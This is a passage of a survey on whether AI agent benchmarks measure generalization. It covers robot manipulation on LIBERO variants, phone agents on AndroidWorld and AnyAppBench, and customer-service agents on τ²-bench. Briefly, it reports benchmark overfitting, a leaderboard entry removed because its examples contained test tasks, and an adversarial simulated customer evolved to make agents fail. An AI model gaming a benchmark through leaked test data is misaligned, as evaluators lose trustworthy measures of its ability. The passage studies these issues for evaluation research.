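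The figures for new tasks are less reliable than those for positions. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. Researchers who run the test in the usual way therefore tell the robot to do the old task but grade it on the new one. Nobody knows which published results have this problem. In a re-evaluation posted to an online issue thread, π0.5 scored 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. The fault also affects the wording column, because a model that still receives the original sentence isn't being tested on new wording. The fault can't explain the collapse on swapped positions, because the correct instruction doesn't change there.

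### How far the object moves and how often the robot looks

LIBERO-PRO also includes tests that move one object by a set distance. In tests by Singh and Kanjilal, π0.5 succeeded 91% to 92% of the time after a 7 cm move, about 60% after 14 cm, around 10% after 28 cm and 0% after 35 cm. A model that simply repeated a trained path should fail after a move of a few centimetres, so π0.5 does adjust its motion to what it sees, but only within a limited range. Half of the 35 cm tests are impossible, for example because the object starts out of reach, which accounts for part of the drop at that distance.

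Ide and colleagues took more care to keep the task solvable. They moved the target by 4 to 12 cm and kept only positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA and π0.5 both scored about 98% on LIBERO's standard starting states, but at the new positions X-VLA scored 22.1% and π0.5 scored 89.5%. Models with similar LIBERO scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they generalize.

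The gap also depends on how often the robot observes its surroundings. These models plan several movements at a time and carry them out before processing new camera images. By default, π0.5 makes 50 movements between observations, so for 2.5 seconds it is in effect replaying a fixed sequence. Its success rate at the new positions was 40.2% with this setting and 89.5% with an observation after every ten movements. More frequent observation made no difference to X-VLA, so its failures must have another cause.

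Further training on a particular task can narrow a skill without lowering the standard score. After additional training on one task, π0.5 still succeeded 100% of the time from the usual starting states, but its success at the new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Ide and colleagues tried seven training methods on each of three tasks, and success at the new positions fell in all 21 cases.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a drop under changed conditions can mean only that a model generalizes weakly beyond its training. To look for overfitting to the test, they drew new starting states from LIBERO's narrow range. Scores moved by less than one point, so the models had not memorized the 50 states used in the test. They then tried CALVIN, another robot benchmark, in which each test is a chain of five tasks. Its training examples place blocks in many positions, but the test always uses the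 same positions. When the researchers drew test positions from the full training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks per chain to 3.14. Because the new positions came from the training range, unfamiliarity can't explain the loss, which suggests that developers had tuned the model to the fixed test.

### How far newer policies recover

Several policies from 2026 do much better than π0.5 when objects move or tasks change. π0.5 averages 11% on LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reached 27% by training the part of the model that produces movements before introducing any instructions. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reached 45%, and RageVLA reached 55%.

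RageVLA achieves its improvement with about a fifteenth as many parameters as π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal cut LIBERO's human demonstrations into phases such as approaching and grasping, moved the objects to random places, and shifted each phase's motion to match. They kept only the results that completed the task in simulation, which left 132,610 training examples. Because objects were almost never in their original places, the policy could not succeed by learning one path. The policy also receives a list of objects and their positions, which a separate vision component estimates from the camera image.

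To check that the policy uses this list, they gave each object in it the position of another and left the camera images unchanged. Success on the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that relied on remembered paths should have done well, because those paths were still correct.

RageVLA does best on the kinds of variation it saw in training. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the colours or textures of objects, and RageVLA scored 72% on new appearances, well below the three older models. They took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but random placement can produce swapped positions. RageVLA's result on swapped positions therefore shows skill across positions more than an ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of change. They do not claim that it generalizes beyond LIBERO's 130 simulated tasks.

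Results on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark by Fei and colleagues, show the same dependence on training. The benchmark has 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks, with changes such as a new camera angle, different lighting or another starting pose for the arm. After training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, one model improved from 67.9% to 79.5% overall. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera angles, but rose only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

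Some recent models reach similar totals without such training. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that scored 96.8% on LIBERO scored 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training, and *Copper-Policy* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5. These totals are much higher than scores on LIBERO-PRO's position tests, partly because most LIBERO-Plus variants leave the target object where it was.

LIBERO-Plus also has a fault that makes some models look less robust than they are. Ide and colleagues found that in 85% of the variants, the software adds stray settings to the end of the instruction, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the scores of two related models by between 18 and 52 points, depending on the model and the group of tasks, while the other eight models' scores changed by at most about eight points. Much of the two models' apparent weakness to new camera angles or lighting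 was therefore caused by the added text.

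## AndroidWorld tasks carried out in unfamiliar apps

Researchers can test a phone agent by keeping the goal and replacing the whole app. This is a larger change than moving an object a few centimetres, as robot researchers do to test a policy. The new app has different menus, labels and buttons, so a replay agent's recorded taps would almost always fail. The main study of this kind builds on AndroidWorld, a widely used test of phone agents.

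### What AndroidWorld varies

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 task templates for 20 real Android apps, including a calendar, a recipe manager and an expense tracker. Four of the apps account for 59 of the templates. Each time a task starts, software randomly picks new names, dates, messages and other values, and fills the app with matching data, including items the agent should leave alone. If the agent has to delete Friday's events, for example, the calendar also holds events on other days. Afterwards, a checker inspects the app's database, its files or the screen to determine whether the agent reached the goal.

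Random values rule out memorised answers, and they can also change the steps a task requires. In the expense tracker, the categories "Housing" and "Social" are visible immediately, but "Food" appears only after a sideways scroll. Rawles and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4 Turbo that could add expenses in the visible categories but consistently failed when the task required a hidden one. Its score on the whole benchmark ranged from 26.3% to 33.2% over three draws of the random values.

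The interface stays the same, however. Every run uses the same app versions on the same simulated phone, and the clock starts at 15:34 on 15 October 2023. D'Oro and colleagues point out that AndroidWorld, unlike their DigiWorld, doesn't systematically vary themes or the apps' initial data. An agent that has learned where to find "Food" in the expense tracker can use that knowledge every time. AndroidWorld is therefore a within-template test for a developer who has worked on these templates.

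Most tasks also start from a clean state. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead made agents take over from other agents partway through failed attempts. FinalRun, one of the agents tested, solved 68% of 104 tasks from the beginning, 43% when it took over just before the other agent's first mistake, and 39% when it took over just after. Most of the drop therefore came from continuing another agent's work, even before anything had gone wrong. MobileRun, which used the same language model, dropped less, from 80% to 70% and 67%.

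### Scores near 100%

The best agent in the original paper solved 30.6% of the tasks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 9 November 2026, the public leaderboard listed five agents at 100%, each from a single run. According to the leaderboard, the models behind one of the five, AGI-0, were trained on AndroidWorld tasks. Two software engineers scored 80% in 2024, with one attempt per task. Most of their errors were misreadings or slips such as a wrong file extension, but some came from unfamiliar interfaces.

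Single models without such elaborate software around them score lower. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for its own model and 80.2% for Gemini 3.1. The leading agents' scores also depend on the test conditions. *Coati* (2026) describes an agent that averaged 86.5% over three runs. Under the same conditions, Artemis scored 77.6% and FinalRun 59.9%, although the leaderboard lists them at 99.1% and 97.4%. Differences in the underlying models and the agents' access to the phone may explain much of these gaps.

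Favreau and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an agent reached the top of AndroidWorld. Their agent, Minitap, averaged 98.0% over three runs with values not used in development, and it solved 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs (pass^3). They had developed it over 27 rounds of changes, using 12 other sets of values for the same 116 tasks. Most changes were general, such as reading a whole list before counting its items. A few were tied to the wording of the goal, such as a fixed procedure for planning a route through named places.

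Before these changes, Minitap averaged 83.2% on AndroidWorld with different values, so its failure rate fell from 16.8% to 2.0%, a drop of 88%. On MobileMiniWoB++, a phone version of MiniWoB++ that was not used in development, its success rate rose from 64.1% to about 71%, which removed only 20% of the failures. The two benchmarks contain very different tasks, and the gain on MobileMiniWoB++ is uncertain, with an interval from −0.5 to 14.7 points. Still, one would expect this pattern if the changes mostly helped with familiar templates.

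### The same goal in another app

Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, built AnyAppBench to separate knowing a task from knowing an app. It covers ten categories, such as notes, text messages and maps, with ten templates in each. Of these 100 templates, 48 keep the goal of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new. The team ran each category's templates in AndroidWorld's own apps and in other apps with the same function. The 11 original apps and 41 new ones give 520 task-app pairs.

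One task is to set an alarm for 6:00 PM. In every clock app, the agent gets the same instruction, the same step limit and the same six basic actions, such as tapping, swiping and typing. It succeeds if an enabled alarm exists for that time. The apps differ in how the agent finds the alarm screen, enters the time and saves the alarm. The checker can read stored alarms directly in two of the six apps, but relies on what the screen shows in the other four.

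Tran and colleagues don't report alarm-setting separately, but four of the seven new clock templates concern alarms. Across all seven, the study's 13 agents averaged 87% in Google Clock and 18% in an app called Clock You.

The main result covers 11 agents and excludes two that used a separate model to locate buttons on the screen. With every app weighted equally, the 11 agents succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a difference of 11.4 percentage points (95% interval 9.1 to 14.1). The table gives averages for all 13 agents, calculated from the results for each app.

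| Category | Original app or apps | New apps, average | New apps, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do lists | 40% | 27% | 23–33% |
| Notes | 38% | 25% | 18–34% |
| Finance | 33% | 20% | 14–24% |
| Music | 34% | 20% | 12–29% |
| Calendar | 32% | 19% | 11–37% |
| Text messages | 74% | 65% | 59–71% |
| Files | 48% | 45% | 32–57% |
| Maps | 33% | 36% | 34–38% |
| Contacts | 70% | 31% | 14–49% |
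| Clock | 83% | 53% | 31–68% |

The original apps have the higher average in nine of the ten categories. The exception is maps, where the new apps average slightly higher. The original apps' lead is largest for contacts and clocks, where they are Google's own. Two new file managers and one new calendar app score higher than the original app in their category.

The published interval is too narrow to support a claim about other apps. It comes from resampling combinations of agent, app and template, but nine of the ten categories have only one original app, and that app affects every comparison in its category. Treating the categories as the independent units gives an average gap of about 14 points across all 13 agents, with an interval of roughly 6 to 23 points.

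The paper is also inconsistent about which clock app is the original. Its results mark Google Clock, as the table here does, but its inventory marks a different app called Clock. If Clock is the original, the average gap falls to about 10 points and the interval just reaches zero. This choice doesn't affect the other nine categories, eight of which show a drop.

### Inherited and newly written templates

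In unfamiliar apps, the 13 agents' average score fell about as much on templates inherited from AndroidWorld (from 46.0% to 32.7%, or 13.3 points) as on new ones (from 45.2% to 31.4%, or 13.8 points). Developers have had the inherited templates since 2024 and might have tuned their agents to those tasks. If that tuning explained the agents' scores in the original apps, the drop should have been larger on the inherited templates.

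This result doesn't rule out tuning, because practice on AndroidWorld also teaches an agent how the original apps work, which should help with new templates in the same apps. Individual agents also varied widely around the average. UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate apps, scored 53.9% on inherited templates in the original apps but 23.2% on new templates in those apps. When the app changed, its score fell by 25.3 points on the inherited templates but only 4.1 on the new ones. These results are consistent with skill that depends on particular tasks in particular apps. But Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a general model, showed the opposite pattern, losing 3.2 points on the inherited templates and 18.7 on the new ones, so a single agent's results are weak evidence.

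Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell the most on inherited templates, dropping 29.0 points from 81.1% to 52.1%. Tran and colleagues observe that models with high scores in the original apps lose the most. This is partly because those models have more points to lose. UI-Venus-7B started at 25.1%, so it could not have lost 29 points. As a share of their original success rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 36% and the much weaker GUI-Owl-7B lost 38%, but UI-Venus-7B lost only 10%, so losses also vary considerably among the weaker agents.

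### Telling the agent what to do

An agent might fail in a new app because it can't work out the steps or because it can't find the right controls. To separate these two causes, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals from each instruction, without seeing any app. For setting an alarm, the sub-goals might be to open the alarm section, choose the time and save. Five smaller agents then attempted the tasks with and without the lists.

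| Categories | Without sub-goals | With sub-goals | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, files, maps, contacts, clock | 37.8% | 40.9% | +3.2 (0.3 to 6.1) |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendar | 18.3% | 14.8% | −3.5 (−5.0 to −2.0) |

In the first group of categories, sub-goals helped more in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points), so the gap in success widened from 14.9 to 18.8 points. This difference in benefit could easily be due to chance (interval −4.4 to 13.1 points). Results for individual apps varied much more. With sub-goals, success rose from 48% to 70% in Google Contacts and fell from 35% to 20% in Simple Contacts Pro SE.

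Calendar had the largest loss in the second group, at 7.3 points. Much of the group's loss came from Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell by 10.7 points, while the other four agents lost between 0.9 and 3.1 points.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the lists tell agents what to do but not where to find each control. The small effects fit this explanation, but a generic list can also be wrong for a particular app, such as one that requires users to create a category before adding an expense. The experiment therefore shows that these lists didn't close the gap, but it doesn't establish that the agents planned well. It also left out the strongest models. Agents that store what they learn about interfaces, like those in *UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), might get more specific help.

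The researchers also tried to label the cause of each failure in five of the categories. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to read the record of every failed run and assign one of six labels. "Planning" meant a wrong or missing step, and "grounding" meant the agent had a sensible plan but used the wrong control. The other labels covered a mixture of the two, a fault in the agent's software, a problem with the app or checker, and unknown causes.

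People labelled 559 failures from all ten categories for comparison with Gemini's labels. Gemini chose the same label as the person 45.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers merged the six labels into two, one for planning, grounding and their mixture and the other for everything else, agreement rose to 75.3%, but kappa rose only to 0.35. A second judge, based on a Qwen model, agreed with people less often, and the two judges chose the same label out of six in only 25.9% of cases.

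Gemini labelled 79.5% of failures in the original apps and 75.2% in the new ones as planning or grounding problems. Its labels are too unreliable to conclude much from a difference of four points. The human labels are more informative, but only one person labelled each failure, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. By the human labels, grounding accounted for 35% of the sampled failures and planning for 27%. A problem with the app, the simulated phone or the checker was suspected in 11%.

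### Unfamiliar apps or harder apps

The agents' success rate in the new apps was 71% of their rate in the original ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 64% of its success rate on inherited templates, which no fixed list of taps could do. Much of these agents' skill therefore works across interfaces. The study didn't include the agents listed at 100% on AndroidWorld, so how much of their success would carry over is unknown.

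The loss is harder to interpret, because the new apps may be more difficult for anyone to use. Before including a task-app pair, the researchers checked that a person could finish the task with the agent's six actions. A task would pass this check in two apps even if it took five obvious taps in one and twenty obscure ones in the other. The researchers don't report how often people succeed on a first attempt or how long people take.

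The new apps could also be harder to use because of how they were chosen. AndroidWorld's designers mostly chose apps with more than a million downloads, whereas Tran and colleagues looked for varied interfaces and dropped near-duplicates. Rawles and colleagues found that open-source apps are often harder to operate than popular commercial ones, which offer more shortcuts. This may help explain the large gaps for contacts and clocks, where the original apps are Google's. Familiarity would explain those gaps equally well, since models have probably seen many more pictures and descriptions of Google's apps.

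Some results suggest obstacles that have little to do with unfamiliarity. In SicMu Neo, a music player, all 13 agents scored exactly 20% on the five inherited templates, the score an agent would get by solving one template in every run and never solving the others. In Clock You, no agent exceeded 29% on the seven new templates, although several scored above 90% in Google Clock. Agents with such different training would probably differ more if unfamiliarity were the main problem, whereas a difficult control or a faulty checker could make them all fail.

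It is also uncertain which apps were unfamiliar, because Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know which ones the models saw in training. Researchers who train the agent themselves can better control which apps it sees. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes AndroidWorld-Generalization, which tests agents separately on unseen values, unseen templates and unseen apps. Further practice in the unseen apps improved agents' results in them.

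Human success rates for each app would help separate difficulty from familiarity. Suppose people who had used none of the apps attempted each task once. If they scored 90% in the original apps and 79% in the new ones, difficulty alone could explain a drop like the agents' 11 points. If they scored 90% in both, the drop would reflect something particular to the agents. The volunteers would have to be equally new to both groups of apps, which is difficult to arrange for an app as widely used as Google Clock.

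Even then, lack of practice might not be the cause, because some interfaces are easy for people and hard for agents. For example, a button without a text label may be obvious to a person but missing from the screen description an agent receives. Researchers could test for this by training one copy of an agent in the original apps and another in the new ones. If each copy did better in the apps it had practised, familiarity would be part of the explanation. If both did worse in the new apps, those apps would be harder for agents regardless of training.

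## Customer-service tasks in τ²-bench and the range of procedures they cover

A customer-service agent uses the same few tools to handle varied requests from different customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this work with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read or change a database.

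In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer will choose whichever saves more money. The agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell the customer both figures and process the return.

Afterwards, a program compares the database with the only final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the agent's messages contain the two amounts. The conversation can otherwise vary, so an agent that failed to ask the customer to confirm the return would still pass, even though the policy requires it to ask.

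### Telecom tasks built from basic faults

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the shop and the airline and added a phone company. In the phone company tasks, the simulated customer has tools as well as the agent, and can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode when the agent asks.

Software assembles the telecom tasks from basic faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, repair it and check the result. Faults that cannot occur together are in the same group, and a task includes at most one fault from each of 15 groups. This method produced 2,285 tasks, from which the designers selected 114 with two to nine faults each.

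In one task, the software puts a simulated phone in airplane mode and loosens its SIM card, and the customer reports that the phone has shown "No Service" for hours. In a successful conversation, the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and has the customer reinsert it. The checker then confirms that the phone is connected.

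The software also confirms in advance that the repairs together solve the problem and that the problem remains until the last repair is done. An agent that stops after the first repair therefore fails this task. A program that does nothing also fails, although it could pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

An agent could solve most of the 2,285 tasks with the same routine of checking each possible fault in turn, repairing what is wrong and testing the phone again. The agent's policy describes such procedures. Adding faults mostly tests whether the agent can keep following the routine. An agent that handled each fault correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would finish 81% of two-fault tasks but only 39% of nine-fault tasks. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

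Part of the difficulty was guiding the customer. When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself, the success rate rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini.

### Reliability and pass^k

In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. The 30 models in LLM Stats' public table, *Tau2 Telecom*, now average 78.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the top score of 99.3%.

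For work that an agent repeats many times, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. With three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. By contrast, pass@2, which needs only one success, is 100%.

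GPT-4o averaged 61% on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

The table shows the same comparison for newer models on 54 telecom tasks from a later release, τ³-bench. The results come from *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The last column is the cube of the average, which is the pass^3 an agent would have if its chance of success were the same on every task.

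| Agent | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 95.1% | 85.2% | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.4% | 85.2% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 77.8% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 90.1% | 75.9% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 70.4% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer | 80.9% | 66.7% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.8% | 51.9% | 34% |

GLM-5.2 solved every task at least once in three attempts but failed at least once on about 15% of them. Claude Sonnet 5 failed all three attempts on about 17% of the tasks.

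Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in ways that matter to a company. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of requests and never on the rest, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every request. Their pass^8, the average chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same request, is 80% for the first agent and 17% for the second. Only the first agent's failures are predictable enough for the company to send those requests to a person instead.

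pass^k doesn't measure performance on new instances, because each attempt uses the same customer, database and request. Only the conversation varies. A high score can also reflect prepared answers. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

### Tasks written from tool sequences

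People who write benchmark tasks usually start with a story about a customer and then work out which tools the agent needs. Keren and colleagues argue that this covers an arbitrary selection of procedures. The 50 airline tasks, for example, have only 30 distinct tool sequences, where a sequence is the ordered list of tool names in the reference solution. Their method, TASTE, starts from the sequences:

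1. **Sample sequences.** A simple statistical model chooses each tool on the basis of the previous two. A language model judges whether a real request could lead to each resulting sequence, and the sampler learns from these verdicts.
2. **Group them.** The software draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and takes the most central sequence from each group. Replacing one tool with another that does a similar job counts as a smaller difference than replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes it.
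3. **Write tasks.** A language model invents a customer and the database records that make the sequence necessary. An agent then attempts the task with hints, which consist of the correct tool calls in scrambled order with some details missing. If it fails, the software repairs or replaces the task.
4. **Raise the difficulty.** Another model makes the customer vaguer or less cooperative and adds misleading records, while keeping the correct tool calls the same.

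In the first step, the sampler counts how often each tool follows a given pair of tools in plausible sequences and in implausible ones. After smoothing, these counts give two scores, S⁺ and S⁻, and the sampler uses

P(next tool | previous two tools) ∝ (S⁺ / S⁻)^T

The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training. A tool that changes a reservation becomes unlikely just after one that cancels it, because that order occurs mostly in implausible sequences. Training raised the share of airline sequences judged plausible to 86.7%, compared with 6.7% for tools chosen at random.

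One airline task shows the effect of the last step. In the easy version, the customer gives both reservation numbers and asks for each change in order. In the hard version, he withholds the numbers, has a second, similar booking, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50.

Keren and colleagues tested the hinted agent on older tasks that other researchers had already checked. It rejected all eight faulty airline tasks, but its reported accuracy implies that it accepted about two of the nine faulty shop tasks. Some new tasks may therefore be faulty. The researchers also examined the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found them all valid.

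The table compares the corrected original tasks with the new ones. The last column gives the share of tool combinations that are distinct, averaged over combinations of two to six consecutive tools.

| Domain | Distinct sequences | Average length | Distinct three-tool combinations | Share of combinations that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 30 → 50 | 2.8 → 11.4 | 24 → 333 | 37% → 78% |
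| Shop (114 tasks) | 75 → 114 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 92 → 418 | 39% → 65% |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 94 → 114 | 4.5 → 6.5 | 86 → 365 | 38% → 71% |

The new airline tasks have about six times as many runs of three tools as the old ones, but 14 times as many distinct runs, so longer sequences explain only part of the increase in distinct runs. Keren and colleagues also report that the average edit distance between airline sequences rose by 124%, but this is less informative because edit distance grows with length, and the sequences became four times as long.

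### Wider coverage or harder tasks

Across five combinations of domain and simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash's average score over single attempts fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.44–0.61 on the new ones. The headline result gives the range on the new tasks as 0.28–0.61, but the 0.28 is a pass^3 score for the airline. The headline range for the original tasks, also 0.82–0.94, omits a score of 0.72 for the airline.

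The drop in scores is still large, and the new tasks separate agents that had scored alike on the original ones. With Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both solved 72% of the original airline tasks. On the new ones, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64%.

Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on the original benchmark often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. Most of the drop in scores from the original tasks to the new ones seems to come from the step that raises difficulty. In a separate comparison, this step lowered two agents' success rates on airline and shop tasks by 36% to 55%. With the same simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash's total drop was 53% on airline tasks and 50% on shop tasks.

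An extension to AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps and no customer is involved, gives a clearer comparison. It includes scores on the original tasks, and on the new tasks both before and after the difficulty step.

| Agent | Original tasks (24) | New tasks, before hardening (50) | New tasks, after hardening (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
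| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84.0% | 54.0% |

New tool sequences alone did not lower the scores, and three of the four agents did better on them than on the original tasks. If the agents had known only the original procedures, their scores should have dropped even before the hardening. The evidence is limited because each agent made only one run and the original set has only 24 tasks. TASTE also makes its tasks unambiguous before the hardening, which could hide a loss caused by unfamiliar sequences.

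Agents in all three customer-service domains scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long sequences than on tasks with short ones, so the longer airline and shop tasks would probably have been harder even with cooperative customers. Researchers could isolate the effect of covering more procedures by applying the difficulty step to the original tasks and comparing the scores with those on new tasks of the same length. If the scores were similar, the wider range of procedures would have made little difference.

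### The same tasks with a different customer

Xie and colleagues kept the tasks and changed only how the simulated customer behaves, searching for a personality that would make a particular agent fail. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-5.5 read earlier conversations and rewrote the personality to exploit a weakness it found. The software kept a new version only if the agent did worse and the customer rarely broke the rules in the failed conversations. One rule was that the customer had to give known facts when asked directly. The researchers then tested the chosen personality on tasks not used in the search, with three attempts per task.

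| Domain | GPT-5.4, usual customer | GPT-5.4, changed customer | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 (12.3 to 38.9) |
| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10.0 (−7.2 to 27.8) |
| Shop | 78.4% | 71.6% | 6.8 (−5.6 to 19.8) |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 5.8 (−8.2 to 19.9) |

Only the telecom loss is clearly above zero. The other three losses could be real, but 50 to 57 tasks per domain are too few to tell. Even the telecom interval may be too narrow, because it was calculated as if tasks built from the same faults were independent. When Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six other agents, all six lost points on telecom, between 13.0 and 39.5.

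In the failed conversations, customers often gave little information, added requests one at a time or asked for a single step at a time. Agents sometimes believed a customer's report without checking it. Telecom tasks may be especially vulnerable to these problems because the agent depends on the customer to inspect and repair the phone.

Human reviewers checked 150 failures from across the study. They judged the task still valid in 148 and found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143. The failures therefore seem genuine, but the size of the telecom loss depends heavily on which model plays the customer. GPT-5.4 played the customer in the main experiment. When DeepSeek V4 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 played the same personality, GPT-5.4's loss as the agent shrank to between four and five points.

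The 25.3 points therefore reflect a customer chosen to cause trouble, as simulated by one model, and are little guide to how an average customer would affect the score. The usual simulated customer isn't a good stand-in for real people either. On an index of resemblance to human customers, it scored 67.5 for the airline and 72.0 for the shop, while the changed customers scored 73.1 and 74.3. Real people scored above 90 in both.

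### When repeated requests are the job

A company whose customers keep making the same few requests needs only an agent that can handle those requests, which Kapoor and colleagues call a task-specific agent. A templated test suits this purpose well because it can check the same kind of request many times and measure how often the agent fails. Yao and colleagues likewise want agents to be consistent over millions of conversations.

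A test with many unusual procedures could even mislead such a company. In one of TASTE's shop tasks before hardening, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times in one conversation. Few real customers would do that, and an agent that struggled with it might still handle returns very well.

This defence assumes that the mix of tasks in the benchmark matches the company's actual requests. τ²-bench's telecom tasks don't seem to meet this condition, because the designers balanced them by type of problem and number of faults. Every task has at least two faults and six tasks have nine, whereas many real callers probably have only one. A company can correct for such differences by measuring success separately for each kind of request and weighting the results by its own records:

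expected success rate = Σ w_j p_j

where w_j is the share of the company's requests that are of kind j, and p_j is the agent's success rate on that kind. This works only for kinds of request that the benchmark includes.

The defence also requires that failures on rare requests do little harm or that the agent passes those requests to a person. Suppose 90% of requests are common, and the agent succeeds on 98% of those and 40% of the rest. It would score 98% on a benchmark of common requests but fail 78 of every 1,000 real requests, and 60 of those 78 would be rare ones. The company may accept these failures if each costs it a small refund, but probably not if some leave passengers without a flight.

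If the agent passed all the rare requests to a person, only 18 failures would remain, but the staff would have to handle 100 conversations. The agent would also have to recognise the rare requests, and a test made only of common requests can't show whether it does. τ²-bench tests part of this skill, because some of its telecom tasks should end with a transfer to a person. The company would also need to know how often the agent transfers requests it could have handled, since an agent that transferred everything would make no mistakes on rare requests but would save the staff no work.

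## Agents that save procedures and reuse them

An agent that repeatedly gets the same kinds of requests can save a procedure after one success and follow it the next time. A stored procedure is text or code outside the language model, so researchers can read it, delete it or give it to another agent. They can also test how widely it applies by running the same agent with and without it on tasks more or less similar to the original. That is much harder with a routine learned in training, which exists only in the model's weights.

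### From a successful run to a stored procedure

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, gave a GPT-4 web agent a memory of routines, which they call workflows. The agent creates and uses them in five steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and its software records each page and action.
2. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. It has no answer key, so it sometimes approves a failure.
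3. After a success, a language model picks out routines that are likely to recur. From a request to buy dry cat food and have it delivered, it might keep only the search for a product.
4. It replaces specific values with named blanks, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".
5. The software adds the routine to the agent's instructions for later tasks on the same website.

New routines can build on earlier ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent saved a routine for finding a place by name and later extended it into one for finding the place's zip code.

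This agent receives every routine saved for the current site, but a larger memory has to be searched. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method. Software converts the new task and the description of each stored skill into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the agent the five skills that match the task most closely.

The blanks made little difference on WebArena. The agent scored 35.5% with them and 35.6% when Wang and colleagues instead saved whole sequences of actions with their original values. GPT-4 could apparently generalize from a search for cat food to other searches. Removing specific details may help more with finding a suitable procedure. In an example from *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025), washing an apple and putting it in a cabinet follows the same procedure as washing a salt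 shaker and putting it in a drawer. Retrieval was more stable across familiar and new objects when the stored summaries left out object names.

An agent can also run a stored routine as a function, but like a replay agent, the function doesn't check the page between steps. A function for booking flights can type "New York" into a form, but it can't choose from the list of nearby airports that then appears.

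### Agent Workflow Memory with one task per template

Wang and colleagues recognised that WebArena's templates might inflate their method's score, since a workflow saved from one task makes others from the same template easier. They therefore repeated the test with one randomly chosen task per template. The baseline in the table is an agent that reads pages in the same text form but has no stored workflows.

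| WebArena tasks | Baseline | With stored workflows | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 15.0% | 35.5% | 20.5 |
| One per template (197 tasks) | 20.5% | 33.2% | 12.7 |

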